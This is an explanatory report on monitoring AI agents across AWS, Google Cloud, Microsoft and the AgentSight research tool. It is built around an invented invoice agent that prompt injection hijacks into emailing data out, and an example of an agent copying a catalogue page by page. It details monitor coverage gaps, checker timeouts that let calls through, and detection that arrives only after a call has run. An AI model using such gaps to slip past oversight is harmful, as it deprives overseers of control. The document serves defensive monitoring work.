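A company's flow logs record an AgentCore agent's traffic only if the agent connects through the company's own virtual network. AgentCore can also run agents with direct internet access on a network that AWS manages, and the company has no flow logs for that network.

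Flow logs are useful for detecting large or unfamiliar transfers. If the invoice agent normally exchanges a few megabytes a day with AWS services and then sends 20 gigabytes to an unknown address, the log would show the transfer even if the sending code had no tracing. A leak by email would be much harder to see, because the agent connects to the same mail server for legitimate messages. Transfers to S3 are also ambiguous, since many customers' buckets share the same addresses.

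DNS query logs fill part of this gap. Before software connects to a named server, it usually queries a DNS resolver for the server's address, and AWS's log records the name, the time and the machine that sent the query. The name may include an S3 bucket's name, which the flow log lacks. A query does not prove that a connection followed. The resolver also answers repeated queries from a cache without logging them, so the log can undercount lookups. The log has no entry when software connects directly to an IP address or uses another resolver.

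### Delays and costs

AWS typically delivers CloudTrail events in about five minutes on average, but doesn't guarantee this. Flow logs take longer because AWS by default groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes, then takes about five minutes to publish to CloudWatch or about ten to S3. Customers can shorten the window to one minute. Most S3 server access logs arrive within a few hours.

In the invented trace of the invoice task, the agent began sending its email 6.9 seconds after it started. A CloudTrail rule would normally detect a problem minutes after the email had gone, but it could still help the company revoke a stolen credential before the next theft. The company can automate this response because AWS makes the events that a trail logs available to EventBridge, a service that starts actions when events arrive.

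CloudTrail's charge for data events is small for a single agent. At $0.10 per 100,000 events, AWS's list price for many years, an agent that reads 10,000 files a day would add about 30 cents a month. Logging every read in a company's account can cost far more. Ten billion reads a month, which a large data-analysis system can produce, would cost $10,000 at that rate. If each record takes 1.5 kilobytes, they would also add 15 terabytes a month to the company's log storage and search system.

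Companies can limit this with advanced event selectors, which restrict logging to chosen operations or resources. A sensible selection would include the buckets that agents use and any others that hold confidential data. Logging only the agents' usual buckets would save money but miss the most important events, which are reads from buckets the agent has never used.

AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of logs in a short time and advises customers to be careful how long they leave logging on. This advice suits a developer looking for a fault but is poor for security monitoring, because nobody knows in advance which hours an investigator will need.

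### What GuardDuty can detect

GuardDuty, AWS's managed detection service, analyses AWS records and issues alerts, which AWS calls findings. Its new AI Protection plan adds three types of finding to those from the other plans.

| Detection | Records used | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous model invocation | CloudTrail events for model calls | A new address, software or model for that identity |
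| Cost harvesting | CloudTrail events for model calls | Unusual token volumes together with other unusual signs |
| Direct prompt injection | CloudTrail data event with a guardrail's decision | The guardrail detects a prompt attack with high confidence |
| Weakened safeguards, in the foundational plan | CloudTrail management events | Someone removes a Bedrock guardrail or turns off invocation logging |
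| Suspicious connections, in the Lambda plan | Network activity of Lambda functions | Contact with a malicious server, or cryptocurrency mining |

Customers don't need to set up a CloudTrail trail to use AI Protection. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, GuardDuty creates a separate CloudTrail channel whose settings the account owner cannot modify. The detections therefore still run if an administrator forgets to configure data events. AWS charges per gigabyte of events that GuardDuty analyses.

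The consultancy Classmethod tried the plan in July 2026, when the console still marked it as a preview (*GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services*, 2026). A second Classmethod post, in Japanese, reports that the channel covers 34 resource types, 14 of them in AgentCore. The channel works in one region at a time and delivers events only to GuardDuty, so a company without its own trail could receive a finding but lack the full set of events around it.

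Although GuardDuty collects AgentCore events, AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes all three findings in terms of model calls, not tool calls. The findings would be useful against someone who steals a key and runs models at the company's expense. However, they would probably miss an invoice agent that sends supplier data to a stranger, because the agent would call its usual model from its usual address with an ordinary number of tokens.

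The injection finding also covers less than its name suggests. It requires a Bedrock guardrail with a prompt-attack filter, and AWS defines the attack as a malicious prompt submitted to the model. Instructions hidden in an invoice reach the model through a tool, so the finding may miss them. All three findings have low severity by default, so a team that reviews only serious alerts would not see them. AWS's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

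GuardDuty's separate S3 Protection plan looks for unusual access to stored files. To detect anomalous behaviour by an identity, GuardDuty takes into account the user, the location and the operation, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. AWS says GuardDuty can also link signals from CloudTrail, flow logs, DNS queries and monitored machines into one finding about a multi-step attack.

### Three rules for the invoice agent

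A company can write its own rules for behaviour that GuardDuty does not cover. The thresholds below are untested starting points to adjust against past logs.

The first rule raises an alert when the role `invoice-agent` reads from a bucket or folder that it has not used in the past 60 days. It needs S3 data events for all sensitive buckets. The rule should compare folders rather than files, because the agent's job is to open new invoices and a file-based rule would raise an alert for each one. Ordinary changes, such as a folder for a new supplier or a new month, would still trigger it. The security team could ask the purchasing department for a list of new suppliers and exclude their folders. The rule will not detect an attacker who directs the agent to copy invoices from its usual folder.

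Denied requests are another sign that an agent, or someone with its credentials, is looking for access it does not have. A rule could use CloudTrail's access-denied events to raise an alert when a role is refused access to more than five different resources in ten minutes. It should count resources rather than errors because a harness may retry the same refused call many times. The alert can also fire when a faulty software release removes a needed permission, or when a model is refused access and tries other folders to finish a legitimate task. The second case is still worth investigating because the agent may be exceeding its task. An agent with overly broad permissions would produce few denials, so the rule works best with narrow roles.

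The third rule looks for use of an agent's temporary credentials outside the agent's runtime by comparing the source address in each CloudTrail event with the addresses that the agent's network uses. GuardDuty has a similar detection for when an outside host uses credentials from EC2, AWS's virtual machine service. AWS's description of AI threats mentions only EC2 credentials, so a company with agents on AgentCore should test whether GuardDuty covers its agents' credentials or write its own rule.

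This third rule would also trigger if a developer tested the agent's role from a laptop, or if a change to the company's network gave the agent a new outgoing address. Some AWS services make requests on a customer's behalf, and CloudTrail records the service's name instead of an address for those requests. For the EC2 finding, AWS suggests automatically archiving alerts for trusted outside addresses. Each exception should cover a single address and role, because an exception for a whole office network would also hide an attacker using a compromised office computer.

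## Google Cloud: managed detection in several stages

GuardDuty's AI findings concern model calls. Google Cloud offers two services that examine other activity by agents hosted on Agent Runtime, part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Agent Platform Threat Detection monitors the programs running in the agent's environment, and related detectors analyze audit logs. Agent Anomaly Detection analyzes the agent's traces. Both services send findings to Security Command Center, where customers review security problems.

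### Malicious programs in the agent's environment

An agent on Agent Runtime runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, a "watcher process" collects information about processes, scripts and libraries while the agent runs. Agent Platform Threat Detection compares programs with Google's threat intelligence on known malicious software. It also looks for suspicious commands and uses machine-learning models to evaluate Bash and Python scripts.

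The overview lists 35 of these runtime detectors. The table describes five of them, with an invented harmless cause for each.

| Detector | What triggers it | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Added malicious binary | A known malicious program runs that was not part of the original workload | An error in the threat intelligence |
| Reverse shell | A process takes its input from a remote connection, so that someone elsewhere can type commands | A remote debugging tool |
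| Container escape | A process uses a known technique to break out of the container | An authorised security test |
| Search for private keys or passwords | A command searches the container for credentials | A user asks the agent to check code for leaked keys |
| Code compiler | A process starts a compiler | A coding agent builds a program |

Separate detectors cover malicious programs that were in the workload from the start. Google Cloud suggests that such a program may come from an attacker who controls the company's build process. In that case, restarting the agent would start the program again.

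These detectors suit agents with narrow jobs. The invoice agent never needs a compiler or a shell, so its use of either would be a good reason to investigate. A coding agent uses both routinely, and its security team would probably have to turn some detectors off.

Threat Detection is on by default, but it cannot monitor any agent in a project whose Container Threat Detection API is disabled, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection*. The watcher can also take up to a minute to start. The invoice task in the earlier trace took nine seconds, so an agent in a new container could complete several such tasks before monitoring began.

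The service analyses events in memory and keeps only those it reports as incidents. This protects privacy, but an investigator who learns of a theft a week later cannot use the service to look up which programs ran on the day of the theft. Findings include the process's command-line arguments by default, but administrators can exclude them because they may contain passwords.

### Suspicious activity in audit logs

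Another 14 detectors, which Google calls control-plane detectors, read audit logs and the agent's output logs. Several look for data leaving the organisation or for misuse of service accounts, the identities that software uses on Google Cloud.

| Activity by the agent | Record | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Saves BigQuery data outside the organisation, for example by copying a table | BigQuery data-access log | High |
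| Extracts BigQuery data to an outside or public storage bucket | BigQuery data-access log | Low |
| Exports a Cloud SQL database to an outside or public storage bucket | Database's data-access log | High |
| Repeatedly attempts changes that its permissions do not allow | Admin activity log | Medium |
| Signs a token to act as another service account | Identity service's data-access log | Low |
| Fetches a service-account token from the metadata server | Agent's output log | Low |

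The severity ratings are a poor guide to which findings a team should read first. Extracting BigQuery data to an outsider's bucket is rated low, but copying the same data to an outsider's table is rated high. Findings from the token detectors are also rated low by default. Ordinary software on Google Cloud gets credentials from the metadata server, so many token requests will be legitimate, but a stolen token can give an attacker access to everything the agent's account can reach. A team could raise an alert when a low-severity token finding and any export finding involve the same agent on the same day.

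These detectors are on by default, but half of the 14 read data-access logs from Cloud SQL or the identity service, and those logs are off by default. A company with default settings would not detect database exports or signed tokens, and would see no error message about the gap.

The detector for denied permissions uses the admin activity log and counts attempted changes. It would probably miss an invoice agent that tries to open one forbidden folder after another, because those attempts are reads. To detect this, a company needs its own rule, like the access-denied rule for AWS.

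If text in an invoice led the agent to e-mail supplier data to a stranger, these detectors would probably all miss it. The evidence would be in the trace, but the agent would not have started an unusual program, exported a database or requested a new token.

### Three stages of trace analysis

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces in three stages:

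1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan all sessions and select unusual ones.
2. A language model examines each selected session, decides whether it contains a threat and explains the decision in plain language.
3. Where a case needs closer examination, the service analyses individual tool executions, including the history of their parameters.

The second stage is a model reviewer, and the first stage reduces the number of sessions it has to read.

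The service looks for four of the ten risks listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit: misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that spread or repeat, and agents that abandon their assigned role. Misuse of tools includes prompt injection through material the agent reads. Google adds a fifth category, resource exhaustion, for excessive use of computing power, model tokens or network capacity.

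The first stage limits what the whole service can find, because the language model analyses only the sessions that the first stage selects. In the earlier example, a company runs 10,000 tasks a day, ten of them harmful. If each task is one session and the first stage selects 60% of the harmful sessions and 2% of the harmless ones, the language model receives about 206 sessions instead of 10,000. If it then flags 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, the company gets about five correct alerts and ten false ones a day, a precision of roughly 35%.

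The single detector in the earlier example had a precision of 8%, but it caught nine of the ten harmful tasks. In the staged system, even a perfect language model could catch no more than six. These numbers are invented. The staged system's limit would matter most when an agent sends one e-mail to the wrong person, because that session has about the same length, tools and token count as a harmless one.

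A customer can see how much the first stage filters out. Google's reference page *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions* lists counts of all sessions, sessions the language model scanned, and sessions with a finding. If the model scanned 2% of sessions, the security team could read a random sample of sessions without findings to estimate what the service missed.

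### Copying a catalogue page by page

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* reproduces Google's example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. The agent has a tool named `list_inventory`, which returns part of the catalogue at a time. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a different offset (the position where the page starts). The agent could copy a catalogue of 5,000 items in 50 calls.

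No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy. An audit log, if it covered these reads, would contain 50 successful requests from an agent with permission to make them. A rule applied to each call separately would not flag any of them.

The first stage selects the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model then processes the full exchange and classifies the activity as systematic copying of the catalogue, based on the large pages and the jumps in offset. The service reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking this user's access to the tool, adding authorisation checks for bulk access, and creating an alert for requests with large offsets.

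The example supports reading whole sessions, but it is fairly easy to detect because any count of calls would reveal 50 nearly identical ones. It is harder to tell whether the user was allowed to have the catalogue, since a warehouse manager preparing for the annual stocktake could make exactly the same requests. Unless the trace includes the user's role or the reason for the request, the language model's verdict is a guess that a person has to check.

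The category could also send the finding to the wrong team. "Resource exhaustion" suggests a cost or capacity problem, which many companies would pass to the engineers who run the agent. If the catalogue contains confidential prices, the security team needs to see the finding too.

### Which agents the service covers

Anomaly Detection works only for agents that run on Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python. Developers must turn on OpenTelemetry tracing and logging through the ADK. Logs and traces must be stored in the same US multi-region, with the storage's analytics features turned on, and the service needs permission to read that storage. The agent must also have already produced some telemetry.

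For anomaly detection, the records must include the text of prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Set up tracing*, the basic telemetry setting leaves this text out, and a separate setting adds it along with user IDs. A developer who turned on only the basic setting would have traces but no anomaly detection. The recommended configuration also opts in to OpenTelemetry's experimental names for AI spans.

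Capturing all this text creates the same privacy risks as in Elastic's system. The text must also be stored in the US, so a European company legally required to keep its customers' data in Europe could not send that data to the service.

Agents that meet the conditions appear in a list of "monitored agents", but Google Cloud does not analyse an agent or charge for it until the customer explicitly enables that agent. Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . agentAnomalyDetectionScopes* describes an optional switch that automatically enrols new agents if they share the same log storage. Administrators should still check that each listed agent's status is active.

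Agents that do not meet the conditions are missing from the list, so an administrator who sees five agents, all active, could wrongly conclude that the company has only five. The table below covers the case where the administrator has enabled everything available for each agent.

| Agent | Threat Detection | Anomaly Detection |
|---|---|---|
| ADK for Python on Agent Runtime, with text capture | Yes | Yes |
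| The same agent without text capture | Yes | No |
| Another development kit on Agent Runtime | Yes, if Google supports the agent | No |
| On Cloud Run, Google's general service for running containers | No, but Cloud Run has its own threat detection | No |
| On another cloud or a staff laptop | No | No |

For an agent in the second row, Google could report a reverse shell but not a prompt injection that misused the agent's normal tools. Administrators can find such agents by comparing the list of monitored agents with Security Command Center's separate list of agents on Agent Runtime. Agents on other clouds or staff laptops will be on neither list, so administrators also need their own inventory.

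### Why detection comes after the call

Anomaly Detection runs asynchronously. The harness writes logs and traces to storage, and the service reads them from there and analyses them while the agent keeps working, so detection adds no delay.

For the same reason, the service cannot stop the call it is examining. It receives the record of a call only after the call has happened, so even a very fast verdict would come too late to stop the invoice agent's e-mail. Google describes its analysis as "near real-time" without giving a time in seconds.

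According to Help Net Security, an application can retrieve findings through Google's API and check them in a callback, a function that the development kit runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. If the severity and probability exceed thresholds set by the company, the callback can still block further tool calls or halt a later turn. Google's *Types of callbacks* describes one that runs just before the agent's main logic and can skip that logic by returning its own reply.

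If the inventory finding arrives after 30 of the 50 calls, the callback detects a critical finding whose probability is 95% before the next call and refuses that call. The user already has 3,000 items but does not get the other 2,000. This kind of blocking works well against harm that builds up over many calls, but it cannot prevent harm that a single call completes, such as sending a confidential e-mail or deleting a database.

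Blocking also brings back some of the delay that asynchronous detection avoids, because the application has to request findings while the user waits. A company could limit this by checking only before calls that send, delete or export something. The company also has to decide what happens if the API does not respond. It could reasonably let the invoice agent read invoices but hold the agent's e-mails until the check succeeds.

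Each finding belongs to a single session, so a callback that checks only the current session would let a blocked user start again in a new one. The API returns a user ID with each session, which the application can use to block the user across sessions. The API can filter sessions by time and severity but not by user, so the application has to find that user's sessions itself.

### Release status and error rates

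In September 2026, Anomaly Detection was in private preview, and customers had to request access through a form. Google Cloud's documentation also marked every detector in Threat Detection, including the control-plane detectors, as a preview. The release notes in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center* (2026) announced more runtime detectors in April and a detector for malicious agent skills (add-on capabilities) in August. From mid-April to mid-August, they announced general availability for several other features, but not for these two services.

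In this documentation, Google gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either service. The inventory example shows how Google intends the stages to work together, but not how often they succeed. By contrast, the data company Snowflake has measured false alarms in its own review of agent sessions.

Google defines the 95% in that example as the probability that the finding is an anomaly. The service produces this number for each finding, so it is not an error rate either. Testing it would mean collecting many findings with a probability near 95% and checking whether about 95 in every 100 were anomalies. An anomaly can also be harmless, as with the manager's stocktake, so the share of findings that need a response could be much lower.

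Customers with access can test the service before they let its findings block anything. They could use a test agent to stage sessions with known problems, such as a copied catalogue or an injected instruction, and count how many the service reports. For a few weeks, the callback could also record what it would have blocked in real traffic, and staff could review those cases. Google engineer Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, quoted by Help Net Security, says Google is working on detectors that customers define themselves, in ordinary language combined with fixed rules. Customers will be able to check these detectors' accuracy on past traffic.

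## Microsoft: agent identities and checks on tool calls

Microsoft offers checks that can block a tool call before it runs, whereas Google's Anomaly Detection examines calls after they have run. Microsoft's directory service, Entra, which holds the accounts of a company's staff and software, can also give each agent its own identity.

### An identity for each agent

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Microsoft's cloud, reads invoices from the file service SharePoint and sends mail through Outlook. In Entra, a developer creates a blueprint, a template for agents with the same purpose, and then creates an agent identity under it. According to Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*, each agent identity belongs to only one blueprint, which can have many identities.

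The blueprint holds the credentials. To act as the invoice agent, the software signs in as the blueprint and exchanges that sign-in for a token in the agent's name. Anyone with a blueprint's credentials can therefore act as any agent under it, as Graeber points out in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. If the invoice and payroll agents shared a blueprint, one stolen secret would expose both. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) advises security teams to monitor for new credentials on blueprints.

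An agent can get access in three ways:

| How the agent works | Identity in the token | What the agent may do | Where Entra logs the sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in user | The user, with the agent as the acting software | Only what both the user and the agent may do | Non-interactive user sign-ins |
| Under its own permissions | The agent | What an administrator has granted it | Service principal sign-ins |
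| Through its own user account | The agent's account, with the agent as the acting software | What the company has granted for that account | Non-interactive user sign-ins |

A service principal is an account for software, and a non-interactive sign-in is one that software makes for a user. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, of the security company Semperis, obtained tokens in all three ways and found that the tokens' contents matched Microsoft's documentation.

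If the clerk cannot open payroll files, the invoice agent cannot open them while acting for her. But when the agent uses its own permissions, it can open any file they allow, no matter who made the request. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, warns that the identity that invokes an agent may differ from the one the agent acts as. A clerk without payroll access could therefore get payroll figures through an agent that has it. The token would identify only the agent, so the company would need the application's log or the agent's trace to find the clerk.

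This difference also affects containment. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that access rules aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts for a user. A rule that blocks the invoice agent could therefore fail to stop it when it acts for a clerk. Once an investigation finds that an agent's action was malicious, Graeber recommends disabling the agent's identity until remediation is complete.

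### What the logs recorded in two tests

Graeber, who writes for the security company Red Canary, tested the logs in May 2026, while Entra's agent identities were still in preview. In one test, an agent acting for him sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address. He found three records with the same token ID:

| Record | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
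| Exchange mail record in Purview, Microsoft's compliance and audit service | Agent ID, user, recipient and subject |
| Activity log of Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 | The request that sent the mail, the token's permissions and the original network address |
| Entra sign-in log | The agent's name and blueprint, and signs that it was acting for a user |

The mail record alone would have misled an investigator about where the request came from, because the network address in it belonged to Microsoft. None of the records contained the text of the email or a prompt. According to the mail record, the agent did not save a copy to the sent items, so Graeber could not have counted on finding the message in his own mailbox.

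The records list PowerShell, a scripting tool, as the software that made the request. The test is good evidence of what Microsoft logs about agent identities, but it does not show how useful these logs are for explaining a model's decisions.

In the second test, an agent used its own permissions to add a secret to a blueprint. The audit log entry listed the agent as "notAgentic" and included no network address. Only the sign-in log identified it as an agent. Microsoft's page on agent logs describes a field that marks agents in audit records, but according to its FAQ, audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. A company can check how its audit log labels agents by having a test agent make a harmless change and reading the resulting entry.

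The audit record also lacked a token ID, so Graeber matched it to a Graph request by agent and time. The two records he published are not fully consistent. The audit record lists the production blueprint as the target, but the Graph request, from 59 seconds earlier, contains the development blueprint's ID. This could be a slip in the published example, or the records could describe two different actions. Graeber warns that matching records by inference is error-prone.

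Microsoft warns that existing monitoring rules do not recognise the new agent types and need extending. Some agents may also lack an agent identity. Entra Diff reports that in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically migrating agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code, to agent identities. A search for agent identities alone would miss agents that have not yet been migrated.

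### A check before the email goes out

Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool call to an outside checker. The checker can be Microsoft's security product Defender, another supplier's product or the company's own service. For the invoice agent, the check would work as follows:

1. The clerk asks the agent to email the result to the purchasing manager.
2. The agent selects the mail tool and fills in the recipient and text.
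3. Copilot Studio sends the proposed call to the checker and waits.
4. The checker answers "allow" or "block".
5. If the answer is "allow", the tool sends the email. If it is "block", the agent stops and tells the clerk that her message was blocked.

According to Microsoft's developer guide, the checker always receives the user's message, the tool's definition, the proposed arguments, and the IDs of the agent and conversation. It may also receive recent chat messages, earlier tool results, the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool, and the user's ID. The earlier tool results are especially useful against prompt injection because they can contain the invoice text. But a checker may not use everything it receives. For example, Pangea, a security vendor, says its integration with Copilot Studio does not scan tool outputs.

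Microsoft's guide gives an example in which a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent has looked up the customer's address, but its proposed call also has an outsider's address in the "bcc" field. The checker blocks the call and gives that address as the reason. A fixed rule about recipients could also block this call. An email addressed only to a supplier is harder to judge, because the checker has to work out whether the user wanted the supplier to have the information.

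The checker can only accept or refuse a whole call, so it cannot remove the outsider's address and let the rest of the email go through. The check also skips "classic" agents, an older type that does not use Copilot Studio's generative planning.

If the checker doesn't answer in less than 1,000 milliseconds, the agent runs the tool by default. Microsoft's setup guide describes a setting that blocks the request when the checker is late or returns an error, but a note in the same guide says the tool will run if no decision arrives within a second. Pangea's documentation says the chosen setting applies. Before relying on the setting, a company should connect a test agent to a checker set up not to answer.

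When Defender is the checker, it also raises an alert for each blocked call. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, these alerts appear only if an administrator has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender. Without this connection, Defender would still block the email, but the security team wouldn't see an alert.

Using another supplier as the checker creates a privacy risk because prompts and tool results leave Microsoft's service. Microsoft warns that the supplier may process and store them in another region.

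### Foundry and the Agent 365 gateway

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and hosting AI applications and agents. Its guardrails, which are sets of safety controls, use classification models to detect harmful content at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. According to Microsoft, the tool-call check examines the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the tool-response check examines what the tool returns.

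For the invoice agent, the tool-response check could detect a hidden instruction when the invoice text returns from storage. If it misses the instruction, the tool-call check could still stop the resulting email. That check may be less effective, because an email listing ordinary prices contains no harmful text even when it goes to the wrong person. Microsoft says developers attach a guardrail to a hosted agent through an optional setting, so a security team should confirm that each agent has the intended one.

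Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for managing agents built on different platforms. Its tool gateway connects these agents to MCP servers for Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other business systems. Trent explains in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that Defender evaluates both the calls and the responses that pass through the gateway. One set of rules can therefore cover many agents without each developer writing separate checks.

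An agent can appear in Agent 365 without having its tool calls checked in advance. According to Devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft release note, agents that use Agent 365's development kit get detection and alerts in near real time, while those that use the gateway get checks that can block a call before it runs. Administrators should record which connection each agent uses.

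The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent reached the purchase orders through the company's own MCP server, the company would have to register that server with Agent 365 and route its traffic through the gateway for the checks to apply. Microsoft says that internal servers not set up this way have no policy enforcement and give administrators no visibility into their tools. The guardscope study measures such gaps in several gateways, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

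### Combining alerts, mail records and sign-ins

When Defender blocks an email from the invoice agent to an unknown address, an analyst still needs to check whether earlier emails got through. Purview holds the mail and file records, and Entra holds the sign-in records. A company can combine these in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

The analyst first searches Purview for mail sent by the same agent and notes each token ID. The analyst then searches the Graph and sign-in logs for those IDs to find the original network address, the permissions and, if the agent was acting for someone, the user. Purview may also contain a record of a Copilot Studio agent's other tool calls. Directions on Microsoft (2025) lists this logging among the features of Defender's runtime protection.

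A company could turn the search into a rule for Sentinel. In words, the rule would be:

*Every ten minutes, find emails that an agent sent outside the company to an address it has not used in the past 60 days. Use the token ID to add the matching Graph request and sign-in. Raise an alert with the agent, user, recipient, subject and original network address.*

This rule is untested. It would raise an alert for each new supplier, just as the AWS rule would for each unfamiliar folder. It would miss confidential data sent to a familiar address and email sent through a service outside Microsoft 365.

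The rule should also allow for late records. In Graeber's email test, the sign-in record was generated almost two minutes after the email. If the rule runs before that record arrives, it should still raise the alert and add the sign-in later.

The same token ID can appear across many tasks. Microsoft's sample token for an agent acting under its own permissions is valid for about eight hours, during which the agent could process hundreds of invoices. The harness therefore also needs to log a task ID, as with AWS's temporary role sessions. The conversation and plan IDs that Copilot Studio sends to the checker can help identify the task, but the three records in Graeber's test do not contain them.

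### Release status and independent evidence

Entra's agent identities are generally available, but several services that depend on them were still in preview when Microsoft last described them.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Entra agent identities | Generally available, except for some parts such as the creation wizard |
| Outside checker for Copilot Studio | Setup guide labelled preview in February 2026 |
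| Foundry checks on tool calls and responses | Preview |
| Defender for Agent 365, including checks at the gateway | Announced as a preview in April 2026 |
| A company's own MCP servers behind the gateway | Preview |
| Entra's detection of unusual agent behaviour | Preview |

Microsoft announced the general release of agent identities after Graeber's tests, so some of the gaps he found may have closed. According to Microsoft, the last feature in the table compares an agent's sign-ins and other activity with its normal pattern. But on July 6, 2026, Datadog Security Labs quoted a Microsoft notice that "all risk detections for risky agents are offline". A company should confirm that the detections are running before relying on them.

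The tests by Graeber and by Vasilevitzky and Elkabas cover identities, tokens and logs, but do not measure how many harmful tool calls Defender or Foundry stops or how many legitimate calls it refuses. The claims that these checks stop attacks come from Microsoft, and its guides to the Copilot Studio check give no error rates.

### Blocking before the call or detecting after it

Checking a tool call before it runs can prevent a harmful email, but it also delays harmless ones. The invoice task has three tool calls and takes nine seconds without checks. With a limit of one second per check, the checks would add at most three seconds, which a clerk would probably accept. For an agent that makes 200 calls, they could add more than three minutes.

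The time limit also restricts which checkers a company can use. A fixed rule can compare a recipient with a list in under a second. A model reviewer that reads a long conversation may not finish in time, in which case the call goes through by default. Detection after the call can use a slower reviewer and more records, as Google's service does.

False refusals also add up. If the company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day with three calls each, a checker that wrongly blocks 0.1% of calls would interrupt about 30 tasks a day. A detector with the same error rate would raise about 30 false alerts a day without interrupting any tasks.

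As with Google's callback, the company has to decide what happens to a tool call when the checker fails. Administrators set this separately for each Copilot Studio environment, so they could put agents that send mail or make payments in an environment that blocks the call.

Finally, the company needs to know which calls bypassed the check. It can compare the emails that Purview attributes to agents with the checker's log of approved calls. An email with no logged approval may have taken another route, or the checker may have failed to answer in time.

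## AgentSight: observing an agent from the operating system

Microsoft's checks examine a tool call before it runs. If the call starts a program, that program can start others, open files and make connections without any further tool call for the checks to examine. All of these actions still go through the operating system, where AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, records them and tries to link each one to the model reply that led to it.

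### Why one tool call starts many processes

A process is a running program. When a coding agent's model issues a command, the harness usually starts a short-lived shell to run it. The command can start other processes. For example, a build tool may start a compiler once for every source file.

Suppose that some suppliers send scanned invoices, and the invoice agent reads them by running a script named `read_scan.sh`. The harness records one tool call, but the script starts three more programs:

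| Process | Started by | What it does | In the harness's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Harness | Runs `read_scan.sh` | Yes, as one tool call |
| Image converter | Shell | Turns the scan into an image | No |
| Text recogniser | Shell | Extracts the text | No |
| Upload program | Shell | Sends the text to an address in the script | No |

The trace would show one successful call to a script whether the upload went to the company's archive or to a stranger.

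Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, describe a session they captured at the security company Sysdig. In ten seconds, the agent went through five rounds of calling its model and running a command. The developer saw a single response, while the kernel recorded 64 uses of `execve` (the system call that loads a program into a process), about 13 per command.

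Sysdig has also published a lower ratio. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the company's "early insight" that about seven processes appear at the kernel level for every action an agent logs. This claim comes from a company that sells kernel monitoring, and the announcement does not specify the agents, tasks or number of sessions behind the figure.

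The ratio must also vary with the task. One call that compiles a large project could start hundreds of processes, while a harness that reads a file through a Python library may start none. Extra processes are therefore not suspicious by themselves, and an investigator needs to know which tool call each one came from.

### How AgentSight joins two records

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that existing tools record either the model's text or the system's activity. With only the second, an agent that is writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent that is writing a malicious one. AgentSight collects both records from outside the agent, without any change to the agent's code:

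1. It reads the model traffic. Agents reach their models over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, and often use a library such as OpenSSL for it. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, where it can copy a request before encryption and a reply after decryption.
2. It records system activity. Probes in the kernel report new processes, opened files and network connections.
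3. It filters out unrelated programs. AgentSight keeps a tree of the agent's process and all its descendants, and the kernel passes on only events from that tree.
4. It links model replies to system events, using ancestry, time and matching text.
5. It gives the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

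The fourth step combines three kinds of evidence. Process ancestry connects a command to the agent even when several other programs lie between them. Timing connects an event to a particular reply if the event follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching checks whether the system calls that follow contain file names, web addresses or commands from the reply.

In the scanned-invoice example, the model's reply might arrive at 2.10 seconds and contain the text `read_scan.sh`. At 2.13 seconds, a child of the harness starts a shell with that name among its arguments. The link is strong because ancestry, timing and matching text all support it. The upload program might start four seconds later, once the text recogniser has finished. It would still descend from the agent, but it would start outside the time window, and the upload address would appear in the script rather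 than in the model's reply. If the harness had received other replies in the meantime, AgentSight could use only ancestry to identify which one led to the upload.

Closeness in time and matching text are only evidence of a link, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that the three signals together "definitively" establish cause. The paper also does not report how often the links are correct. A fair test would need sessions in which the researchers already knew which reply caused each event.

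### What the monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three developer tasks: studying a code repository, writing a monitoring script and compiling a repository. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
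| Compiling | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

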